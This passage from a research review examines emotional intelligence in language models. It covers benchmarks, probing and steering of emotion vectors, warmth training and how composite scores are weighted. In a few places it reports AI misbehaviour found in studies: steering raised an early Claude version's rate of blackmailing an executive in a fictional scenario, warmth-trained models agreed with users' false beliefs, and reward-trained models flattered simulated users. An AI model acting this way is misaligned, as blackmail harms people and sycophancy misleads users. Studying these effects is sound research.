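It may not even separate two ways of understanding them. Maya has just written her own version to suit herself, so she will probably rank it first. A model that ranks human writing above a chatbot's could then get most of her ranking right using little information about her. Almost everyone would also answer some of the yes-or-no questions the same way. For example, few people want advice unconnected to their situation. Scores on both measures could therefore partly reflect general tastes and expectations, which may differ between models for reasons unrelated to emotional skill.

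Five models had a negative average τ, meaning that their rankings tended to run against the participants'. The averages for Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) are close to what guessing would give, and both models put slightly more than half of the pairs in the right order. GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 and Grok 4 averaged between −0.125 and −0.135, which suggests a mild but consistent tendency to rank replies higher when participants liked them less. These three models may rate a chatbot's style above a person's.

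### Whether the skills are independent

The researchers conclude that model rankings on emotion recognition, behaviour, preferred replies and draft quality are "largely independent". Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.097 between predicting preferred replies and predicting preferred behaviour, across 2,200 cases (11 models on 200 conversations each). Performance on one task therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance on the other. This suggests that the two skills have little in common as measured here, but it is only weak evidence that they conflict.

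The rank correlation between the models' averages is −0.36, but with 11 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.31. Without the two Opus models, the correlation is 0.17.

The claim is hardest to defend for emotion recognition. The choice of model explains only 0.3% of the variation in emotion-label scores (η² = 0.003), compared with 20% for preferred replies and 30% for draft quality. Ten of the 11 models score between 0.133 and 0.141. Scores this close together cannot be expected to correlate with anything else across models.

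The emotion labels are scored in two ways, by exact match and with partial credit for near misses. Both use the same predictions, so they should rank the models similarly, but the rank correlation between their published averages is −0.38. The ranking on preferred replies correlates at about 0.66 with the ranking by exact match, but at −0.32 with the ranking by partial credit. The data therefore can't show whether models that recognise emotions better also predict preferences better.

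The list of emotions probably contributes to the low scores. It comes from a standard mood questionnaire and includes both "scared" and "afraid", but not "sad", "lonely" or "hurt". A lonely participant has to choose a substitute, and the model has to predict which one.

Models that are better at predicting preferred replies also seem to write better drafts. The rank correlation between the two skills across the 11 models is 0.56, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.87, which just includes zero. This is the closest *AttuneBench* comes to comparing cognition with interaction, and it tentatively suggests a link between them.

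Noise in the participants' own answers also weakens the correlations. In a pilot, three people tried to predict the participants' answers for seven of the conversations, and they put 50%, 63% and 72% of the reply pairs in the right order. One of the three had been the participant in one of these conversations and, weeks later, predicted only 60% of their own choices correctly. This result comes from a single conversation, but it suggests that a model could understand someone well and still often fail to predict which reply they chose.

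The study has few participants, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so it provides limited evidence about groups. With partial credit, for instance, the emotion-label score averages 0.310 for the six participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for the five with one. All 11 models show this gap, but they were all tested on conversations from the same people, so it may reflect how a few individuals use emotion words.

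### Predicting a conversation and taking part in one

The conversations are real, but the 11 tested models did not take part in them. Most of the measures test how well a model predicts a person's judgements about another chatbot. The tested models do only one thing for the person, which is to draft a reply that the person never sees. Mistral Large grades the draft, and the researchers leave that grade out of their overall score because it depends on a single judge.

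The way a model answers questions can also make it look less able than it is. When asked what had felt off in conversations that participants rated poorly, Sonnet 4.6 never gave a correct answer and Opus 4.7 almost never did. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. It seems unlikely that Opus lost the ability entirely between versions 4.6 and 4.7. The newer model may answer in a form the scoring program does not accept, or avoid criticising another chatbot.

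If recognising emotions helps a model reply, its drafts should be better in the conversations where its emotion labels are more accurate. The correlation between label accuracy and draft quality is 0.09 for exact labels and 0.12 with partial credit. It could be this small because the models make little use of what they recognise, or because the labels are noisy and the judge cannot tell what the participant wanted. The scores are also averaged over whole conversations, so they don't show whether a model that misread the participant at one turn wrote a worse reply at that turn.

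The models labelled emotions less accurately in conversations where the participant's mood worsened than in those where it improved, with average partial-credit scores of 0.195 and 0.287. But they predicted preferred replies slightly better when mood worsened (0.558 against 0.532). The researchers suggest that people whose mood worsens have sharper preferences. If so, it can be easier to predict which reply an unhappy person will prefer than to name what they feel.

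### Evidence for a general ability

Studies that compare models across many tests give a very different impression from *AttuneBench*. An early example is *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), which describes the first version of the test of the same name. In one of the test's 60 questions, an artist accuses a critic of dissecting art like a corpse. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive the critic will feel, and its score depends on how close these ratings are to Paech's.

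The scores correlated at 0.97 with MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 questions on academic and professional subjects, and at 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. Paech concluded that emotional understanding could serve as a proxy for a language model's broad intelligence.

The correlation of 0.97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU is correct for the 16 models with both scores, but their MMLU scores ranged from 27%, where guessing gives 25%, to 86% for GPT-4. Among the seven models with the highest EQ-Bench scores, the correlation is about 0.79. Across nine models, EQ-Bench correlated at only about 0.2 with Wang and colleagues' test of emotional understanding, less than it did with MMLU, an academic exam. This may be partly because Wang's test requires four ratings to add up to ten, which weak models often got wrong.

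Larger analyses have tested directly for a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 50% typical of people. The tests were very reliable, which partly explains the factor's strength. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) reported a general factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten newer benchmarks.

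These results make it reasonable to expect that emotional skills rise with general ability, but they do not test this, because none of the benchmarks in either analysis is about emotion. The 156-model analysis covers science, coding, mathematics, following instructions and similar tasks. The benchmark closest to a supportive conversation is τ-Bench, which tests conversational agents and correlates with the general factor at 0.82.

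### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor was strongest when developers all took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and that it has weakened as they specialised. He measures it with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. On five benchmarks, this component explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months.

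On a set of four benchmarks, the share falls to 64% for models since September 2024, but only four models had complete scores for that period, too few for Krakauer's significance test. The comparison between 92% and 77% also uses small groups, and he treats results from such small samples as provisional. In every group he could test, the general component was clearly stronger than expected by chance, but no second component was. The factor may be weaker than at its peak, but the 75% found across 156 models suggests it is still strong.

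Krakauer also removed the general component to look for more specialised abilities. Scores on hard mathematics and hard science questions were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53). Most of the other correlations became negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills.

Much of the negative correlation comes from the arithmetic. Removing a model's overall level leaves only how far each score is above or below that level, so a score above it on one test has to be offset by scores below it on others. If five tests contribute about equally, the average correlation between the remaining scores will be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. Which tests still rise and fall together is informative, but the negative average is not evidence that improving one skill worsens another.

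### How a general factor leaves room for separate skills

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of a trade-off. Across 29 models and 27 tasks, correlations were mostly positive, averaging 0.56, but three factors fitted the data better than one: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Larger models did better on all three. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches them to follow instructions, did better on reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse on predicting the next word (−0.50). The models are old and the statistical fit was poor, but the result suggests that increasing size can improve every skill, while post-training improves one and weakens another.

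The same could happen with emotional skills. Suppose that a model's score for answering questions about emotions and its score for replying to people each follow this formula:

score = 0.8 × general ability + 0.6 × a skill specific to that task

Suppose also that the two specific skills correlate at −0.5 because training that improves one tends to harm the other. The correlation between the scores then depends on how much the models differ in general ability.

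| Spread of general ability, as a share of the full range | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 1 (all kinds of models) | 0.46 |
| ½ | −0.04 |
| ¼ (leading models only) | −0.35 |

The two scores would rise together across hundreds of varied models but conflict among a few leading ones. This pattern, range restriction with an added trade-off, could reconcile the general factor with FACET's results for nine leading models.

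That explanation fits *AttuneBench* less well, because it covers a wider range of models. Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, predicted preferred behaviour better than the newer and more capable Opus 4.7, so general ability seems to help little with this task. Stronger models may judge replies by higher standards and predict that people will do the same. A participant may have been content with an ordinary reply from GPT-4o mini that Opus would have judged in need of improvement.

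A strong general factor can also coexist with a skill it has little effect on. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, models' scores on visual pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on general benchmarks. The study included very few models in this comparison, so the true correlation could be much higher.

### Results for models from 2026

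Recent models are not far ahead of older ones at naming emotions on the benchmark *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (September 2026), as they should be if emotional skills closely followed general ability. Each sentence in the benchmark involves two people, and the model chooses an emotion for each from five options that are all positive or all negative.

| Model | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3 |
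| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.9 |

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, yet it is only one point behind GPT-5.5. Unlike the emotion labels in Maya's example, these leave plenty of room for improvement, since the best model is about 26 points below the level of human agreement. Size still seems to matter at the lower end, where the smallest model trails the rest by more than six points. Among the larger models, the changes that made newer ones so much better at mathematics and coding have done little for this task.

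Recent models from different companies also label emotions similarly. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (November 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash label what people said in 50 emotional support conversations. Any two of the models gave the same label to 65% to 70% of the 705 messages, or 74% to 81% counting synonyms as matches. The comparison included no human labels, so the models could be sharing mistakes as well as correct answers. But if they mostly recognise the same emotions, large differences in how well they support people are unlikely to come from recognition alone.

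## Whether the abilities share a mechanism and change together in training

Correlations across models are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, so researchers also look inside individual models, and they can train a model in one ability to see whether the others change. Training experiments are also relevant to the claim in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* that post-training causes the gap between understanding people and replying to them.

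### Reading emotions from a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple program that predicts something about the text from these numbers. To predict an emotion, it scores each possible emotion by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, then picks the emotion with the highest score. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the emotion in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

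Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using 400 short situation descriptions for each of ten emotions. The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, identified the right emotion for 63.6% of the descriptions in the test set. Guessing would give 10%, but a program that only weighted the words in each description reached 54.6%. Many descriptions make the emotion obvious, such as one for "afraid" that begins "I was scared". Using the activations therefore improved accuracy by about nine points over using the words alone, which is more than chance would explain with 800 test descriptions.

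Many of the probe's errors are confusions between near-synonyms. In separate tests on pairs of emotions, probes distinguished "lonely" from "furious" 98.8% of the time but "afraid" from "terrified" only 60.3% of the time, slightly less often than the word-counting program did.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) used emotional scenes that contained no emotion words, such as a woman sitting at a kitchen table laid for two, across from a man's photo and a small urn. Keeman tested three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six versions. They were slightly less accurate at identifying which of eight emotions a scene involved. Keeman concludes that detecting emotional content and naming the emotion are separate mechanisms.

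This is only one dissociation, however, and choosing among eight options is harder than choosing between two. Keeman also copied activations from one text into the processing of another, but describes a successful copy in one place as moving the model's answer towards the copied emotion, and in another as helping the model read the original text correctly. These descriptions support opposite conclusions, so the experiment is inconclusive. The more useful result is that emotions are easy to read from the activations of models with no post-training.

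### From the message to the reply

Bollepally and colleagues also studied the model as it replied to 200 opening messages, 20 for each emotion. They told it to reply as a medical assistant in one or two sentences.

While writing, a model gives some earlier tokens more weight than others, a process called attention. Tokens related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the other tokens in the message. This is consistent with the model using emotional information when it replies, but attention doesn't show how much a token affects the reply.

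The researchers then measured how closely each message and reply matched the user's emotion. For each emotion, they calculated a direction in the space of possible activations:

direction for an emotion = average activations for that emotion − average activations for all ten

Cosine similarity measures how closely each text's activations align with this direction. It is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. Similarity fell from message to reply in 77% of cases. It fell most for "furious" (by 0.269) and "angry" (by 0.229), and rose by 0.070 for "grateful".

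This fall is not a failure in itself, since a calm reply that takes someone's anger seriously might help, while an angry one could make matters worse. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be responding appropriately, or that post-training may have given it a general preference for positive or neutral language. To tell these explanations apart, they would need people to rate the replies, and human replies for comparison.

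The labels are a further problem because they describe the whole situation a person had in mind, which the opening message may not reveal. One message labelled "furious" says only that the writer spent five hours baking a cake, and one labelled "grateful" says that the writer's car broke down on the way to work. A model can hardly respond to an emotion that the writer hasn't yet expressed. Even for the messages themselves, the labelled emotion was the closest match only 50.5% of the time.

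The 0.125 figure also describes the tone of the reply, not what the model represented while writing it, because the researchers computed it from the reply's text without the message. A separate measurement taken during writing also declined towards the end of the replies. But these results come from one small model writing a sentence or two as a medical assistant, which leaves little room to express emotion. Larger models in longer conversations could behave differently.

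### Emotion concepts in Claude

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

The researchers began with 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector for that emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The researchers take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

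The vectors track the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. In one test, a user says they feel great because they have just taken Tylenol and their pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions.

To change the model's behaviour, the researchers used a method called steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model is working:

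steered activations = original activations + strength × emotion vector

In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested sealing a dated painting to test the idea. Adding the "loving" vector made Claude encourage the belief and call the user's art a "gift", while subtracting it made Claude reject the belief more bluntly than it had without steering.

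In tests for sycophancy, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made Claude more likely to give in to users who were wrong, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The effects extend beyond emotional conversations. In a fictional office scenario, adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate at which an early version of the model blackmailed an executive from 22% to 72%.

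These experiments provide much stronger evidence than probing does that emotion concepts influence what a model writes, but they don't show whether the model uses the same concepts to understand the user.

### Whether reading and replying use the same representations

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and at the colon that introduces Claude's reply. They used eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a colleague recommended.

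The values at the end of the user's message and at the colon correlated at only 0.11. The values at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (0.87) than those at the end of the message did (0.59). The model seems to have largely switched from representing the user's emotion to representing the tone of its own reply before writing the first word. The correlation of 0.11 is low partly because of how the researchers chose the messages, and it would probably be higher for users sharing good news.

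The researchers also generated dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. The vector for the user's sadness during the user's turn was very similar to the vector for the assistant's sadness during the assistant's turn. Claude therefore appears to use much the same representation for whoever is speaking, and the pattern held when the speakers were labelled "Person 1" and "Person 2". It represents the other speaker's emotion in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the current speaker's emotion. In principle, it can represent a user's sadness in one direction while using another to set a calm tone for its reply.

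Reading emotions and replying to them share some representations. The concepts Claude uses to read an emotion in someone's message also set the tone of its reply, while a second set tracks the other person's emotion. This second set also seems to contain some information about how the current speaker might react to that emotion, which is the kind of link a model would need to fit its reply to the user.

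If Llama works in the same way, there is another reason to doubt that it loses track of a user's anger when it replies. Bollepally and colleagues calculated their directions from descriptions, most of which were written by the person who had the emotion. During the reply, the user's anger would lie mainly in the "other speaker" direction, which their measurement would miss.

Some evidence from Claude also suggests that what the model reads affects how it responds. In one test, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector was considerably more active in the "really good" version just before the reply. In another test, the researchers steered only the activations for descriptions of activities, then had Claude choose between the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised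 an activity's Elo-type rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Changing how the model represents what it has read can therefore change a later choice, though these choices did not involve a person's feelings.

A more direct test would change the model's representation of the user's emotion only while the model reads the message. Researchers would then ask the model to name the emotion in one conversation and to reply to the user in another. If both answers changed to match the new emotion, the two abilities would depend on the same representation. Researchers could also start with the components that produce emotional expression, which *Do LLMs “Feel”?* looks for using inputs without emotion words. If disabling those components also made a model worse at recognising emotions, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism.

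Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Claude's vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean, which influence the output as any other feature of the context does. They mainly object to Anthropic's term "functional emotions". That objection has little bearing on whether the abilities share a mechanism, because a model could use the concept of grief both to read a message and to answer it without having any emotion.

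But their argument weakens the case for a unified emotional ability. A model presumably also uses one concept of Paris for both reading and writing about the city, yet it could answer questions about Paris well and still write poor travel advice. Sofroniew and colleagues say their method could find vectors for many other concepts, such as hunger. Models probably share concepts across tasks for everything they know, and this sharing doesn't show how well a model uses those concepts in each task.

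### Training a model to reason about emotions

If emotional abilities share a mechanism, training one should improve the others. Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, trained four small models on about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with written explanations. A language model generated the questions and explanations from invented conversations between therapists and clients. The researchers tested the models on EmoBench before and after training.

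| Model | Understanding, before | Understanding, after | Application, before | Application, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 60.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.5% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 29.0% | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The two weakest models improved a great deal and the two strongest hardly changed. One likely reason is that the weak models learned to answer in the required format. Sreedar and colleagues report that training made the models better at this. Llama's 13% on the application questions is well below the 24% that guessing would give, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on multiple-choice questions about another subject might have helped Llama nearly as much, but the experiment did not include that control.

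Mistral's improvement is harder to explain this way, since the model started well above chance on application. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the paper's abstract gives scores of 20.5% and 60.0% after training, which don't match the table.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether the abilities change together. The training questions covered both understanding and application, so an improvement in both doesn't show that one helped the other. And because the tests were multiple choice, they don't show whether Llama or Mistral would write a better reply to someone in distress after training.

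### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten responses. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

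The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They added personal remarks or false beliefs to some questions. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they have been feeling down about everything lately and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one says it is sorry and agrees.

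| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7.4 |
| sadness | 11.9 |
| admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| a false belief | 11.0 |
| a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the extra errors were clearly more frequent when users were sad than on plain questions. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

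Unlike Sreedar and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues had a good control. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', so training alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Warm replies were also shorter, but the warm models' error rates were still about 7 points higher after adjusting for length.

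The warm models do not seem to have lost their knowledge. They scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which fell by 8.6 points on general knowledge. The change in style apparently altered how the models used their knowledge. A bad reply therefore does not necessarily mean that a model lacks understanding, since one that tells a sad person the Earth is flat may still choose the right answer in an exam.

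The result for sadness also shows that integration within a reply is not always good. Warmth training made the models' answers depend more on the user's emotion, and this dependence made the answers worse. A model has to recognise sadness to treat a sad user differently, but it can use that recognition to comfort the user or to agree with their mistakes.

In steering experiments on Claude, adding the "loving" vector also made the model more sycophantic. But when Chi and colleagues told a model to reply as a therapist, they found that warmth and agreement need not go together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but did not test this. They found that instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

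The study is good evidence that training one aspect of a reply can damage another. But because trivia questions don't test reasoning about emotions, it isn't good evidence that improving how a model interacts makes it worse at perceiving or understanding emotions.

### Rewarding replies that make simulated users feel better

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model on the effects of its replies. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward came from simulated users, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each conversation worked as follows:

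1. DeepSeek received a character with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.
2. The model in training replied to the character's message.
3. DeepSeek worked out how the reply would make the character feel, changed an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the character's next message.
4. The conversation continued for up to ten turns, and the final emotion score, divided by 100, became the reward.

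The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the most successful version, the model wrote out its thoughts before each reply.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's final emotion (0 to 100), emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Simulated user's final emotion (0 to 100), everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| Following instructions | 70.4% | 68.6% |

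This small model scored 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4, while the small model's general abilities barely changed. Skill in supportive conversation, at least as this test measures it, can therefore improve greatly with little change in general ability. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that interaction scores mostly reflect a model's overall capability, although the two may still rise together across models from different developers.

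The improvement may be smaller with real people. DeepSeek played the users in both training and testing, so the model could have learned what DeepSeek's characters like. The trained model praised users much more often, which may raise a simulated user's score more reliably than it helps a real person. When the researchers made the simulated users more demanding and reserved, the same model scored 59.6.

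Comparing models trained with and without a thinking step gives weak evidence on whether understanding someone helps in replying to them. With one training algorithm, the model that wrote out its thoughts scored 79.2 and the one that didn't scored 61.7. An LLM judge also rated the thinking model higher on identifying what the user needed and on depth of empathy, but lower on offering solutions. With a second algorithm, the gap was only 72.0 to 68.3. The instructions also differed beyond the thinking step, since only the model without thinking received detailed advice to be brief and casual. The thinking instructions asked for a reply strategy, so the thoughts may have helped the model plan its reply without helping it understand the user.

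The general tests cover mathematics, programming and following instructions, so they don't show whether the model also became better at naming or predicting emotions. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether interaction and the other emotional abilities change together.

### Whether post-training produces sympathy without understanding

Lv and colleagues propose that the three profiles arise because post-training determines how a model replies and teaches sympathetic language to the detriment of understanding.

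The first claim has good support. The Qwen model began well on the solution side of a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to 5 (showing empathy), and the two versions that wrote out their thoughts ended at about 4. Developers could presumably make a model with GPT-5's habits reply more like Kimi K2 in the same way, without harming most of its other abilities. This makes post-training a more plausible cause of the profiles, though none of these experiments examined how the nine models in FACET were trained.

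There is also some evidence that models can earn a training reward for making someone feel better partly by offering stock sympathy. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", yet scored far higher than the original model. But the LLM judge also gave one of these models the highest marks for practical, personalised suggestions, so its replies can't all have been generic.

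The claim that this reduces understanding is much weaker. Keeman's comparison of models before and after post-training is the most direct evidence. The figures below show how well probes identified the emotion in scenes without emotion words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama 8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
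| Gemma 9B | 0.989 | 0.987 |

The probe scores are slightly lower after post-training in all three models, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the drop is tiny in the two larger ones. If post-training had replaced knowledge of emotions with mere phrases, the drop should have been much larger. But the probes measure only whether the information is present, so a model could keep it and use it less.

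The results for Claude were similar. When the versions before and after post-training were compared, the activity of their emotion vectors just before a reply correlated at 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and "playful" and "exuberant" less active, and the changes for the two kinds of question were closely correlated (0.90). Post-training therefore seems to have shifted the general tone of Claude's replies more than its reading of particular situations. The researchers used the same vectors for both versions, so they could have missed changes in the representations themselves. But the Olmo 3 models in *Too Categorical to be Human* also developed most of their emotion concepts before post-training.

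Post-training can even reduce stock sympathy, the opposite of what the claim predicts. In one example, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because Claude understands them better. The version without post-training began with "I understand how meaningful our connection is to you" and expressed its concern more gently. The post-trained version told the user directly that cutting off family and friends was a warning sign. However, this is a single example chosen by Anthropic, and the initial training data for the version without post-training probably included chatbot conversations.

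The training experiments also don't isolate human preferences as the cause. Sreedar and colleagues trained their models on written examples, as did Ibrahim and colleagues, and the Qwen model's reward came from simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues think human raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they also suggest models may learn the link from ordinary conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. Their models became less accurate without any further preference training.

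The evidence fits a more modest explanation, in which models mostly already understand emotions and post-training changes how they use that understanding. Post-training can make them warmer, more inclined to offer solutions or more willing to agree, and some of these changes make replies worse. On this view, GPT-5's low interaction ratings on FACET result more from what its developer rewarded than from any failure to understand people.

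A training experiment could test this explanation directly. Researchers would make three copies of one model and train the first on questions about emotions, the second on supportive conversations and the third on unrelated material in both formats. They would then test all three on recognition, reasoning and written replies. The second copy is the most informative:

| Second copy, compared with the third | Most likely explanation |
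|---|---|
| better replies, better recognition and reasoning | the abilities develop together |
| better replies, no change in recognition or reasoning | the model learned to use what it already understood, or learned a separate skill |
| warmer replies, worse recognition or reasoning | sympathy at the expense of understanding |

Researchers could separate the two possibilities in the middle row by editing users' messages to change what the user feels. The second copy has learned to use its understanding if it adjusts its replies to these changes more than the third copy does, but it has learned a style if its replies are just warmer whatever the user feels.

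## How social competence in machines should be measured and reported

Training can change how a model replies while barely changing what it understands. When a single "emotional intelligence score" rises or falls, readers may be unable to tell which of the two changed. The score may not even measure emotional intelligence.

### Whether a score measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is named after, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* illustrates two requirements with mathematics tests. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on a test of another subject, such as geography (discriminant validity). If all tests correlate equally, the scores may only show that some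 models are better at tests in general.

Emotional intelligence scores do poorly on both requirements. EQ-Bench scores correlated much more strongly with an academic exam than with another test of emotional understanding, though few models had taken both emotion tests. GPT-5 came first on HEART but near the bottom for interaction on FACET. In people, by contrast, the choice of tests hardly affects measures of general intelligence. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

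A test can also leave out part of the ability. Multiple-choice questions don't test how well a model writes a reply. Parks and colleagues argue that a text-only test measures something narrower, which they call "linguistic affective competence".

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) targeted an ability with several components. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately, but accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate.

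### Two models with the same score

Suppose that model H identifies 90% of crises but people find only 50% of its replies warm, while model J identifies 50% of crises and people find 90% of its replies warm. The composite score depends on the weight *w* given to crisis recognition:

composite = *w* × crisis recognition + (1 − *w*) × warmth

With equal weights, both models score 70. Any other weights put one of them ahead.

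| Use | Weight on crisis recognition | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ranking | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| Helpline triage tool | 90% | 86 | 54 |
| Companion app | 30% | 62 | 78 |
| Customer service desk | 20% | 58 | 82 |

H suits the helpline, where the tool decides who speaks to a counsellor first. Its coldness could still matter if callers talk to it directly, because they might leave before saying how bad things are.

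J is probably better for customer service, since few customers are in crisis and a curt reply can make an angry person angrier. But neither score measures whether the model can correct a bill, which most customers care about more than its tone.

The companion app is the hardest case. J scores highest with these weights, and most conversations with a companion are ordinary. However, J would miss half the crises, and a lonely person might mention suicidal thoughts to the app before telling anyone else. In a weighted average, enough warmth can offset those missed crises. A minimum score for crisis recognition, such as 85%, would rule J out however warm it was. The developer could then instruct H to be warmer or add a separate crisis detector to J, and would have to test the result again.

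The ranking of real models can also depend on how their scores are weighted. In the Chinese results of *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, GPT-5 scores 72.8% on crisis recognition and Kimi K2 scores 51.1%, but Kimi's interaction rating is far higher. If both measures are converted to z-scores, GPT-5 ranks above Kimi only when crisis recognition gets more than about 65% of the weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better than GPT-5 on both measures, so it ranks higher under any weighting, although Gemini also judged the replies.

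Even a plain average gives some skills more weight than others, though nobody chose those weights. Three of FACET's five answer-key subtests share one list of emotion labels, so skill at choosing from that list affects three-fifths of the score. In Chinese, crisis recognition scores are also about 3.6 times as spread out as social adequacy scores, so they affect the ranking much more.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested how much the weight given to each benchmark affects rankings on a public leaderboard that averages six general benchmarks for 4,576 models. They tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

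They also prove a limit on what a composite can do. If two standardised scores correlate at *r*, no weighted average of them can correlate with both at more than:

√((1 + *r*) / 2)

If two scores correlate at 0.91, a composite can correlate with both at up to 0.98, so combining them loses little. FACET's question and interaction scores correlate at −0.25 in Chinese, which lowers that maximum to 0.61. Even the best composite would account for less than 40% of the variation in at least one of the two scores.

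Combining ranks instead of scores causes other problems. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on measures of accuracy and efficiency in 57 academic subjects. When they ordered each pair of models by a majority of three measures, the results were circular in 51 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. Averaging the ranks avoids such circles, but in 44 subjects adding another model could reverse the order of two models already ranked. These problems disappear when the rankings follow certain regular patterns, and testers can check for them before publishing a combined ranking.

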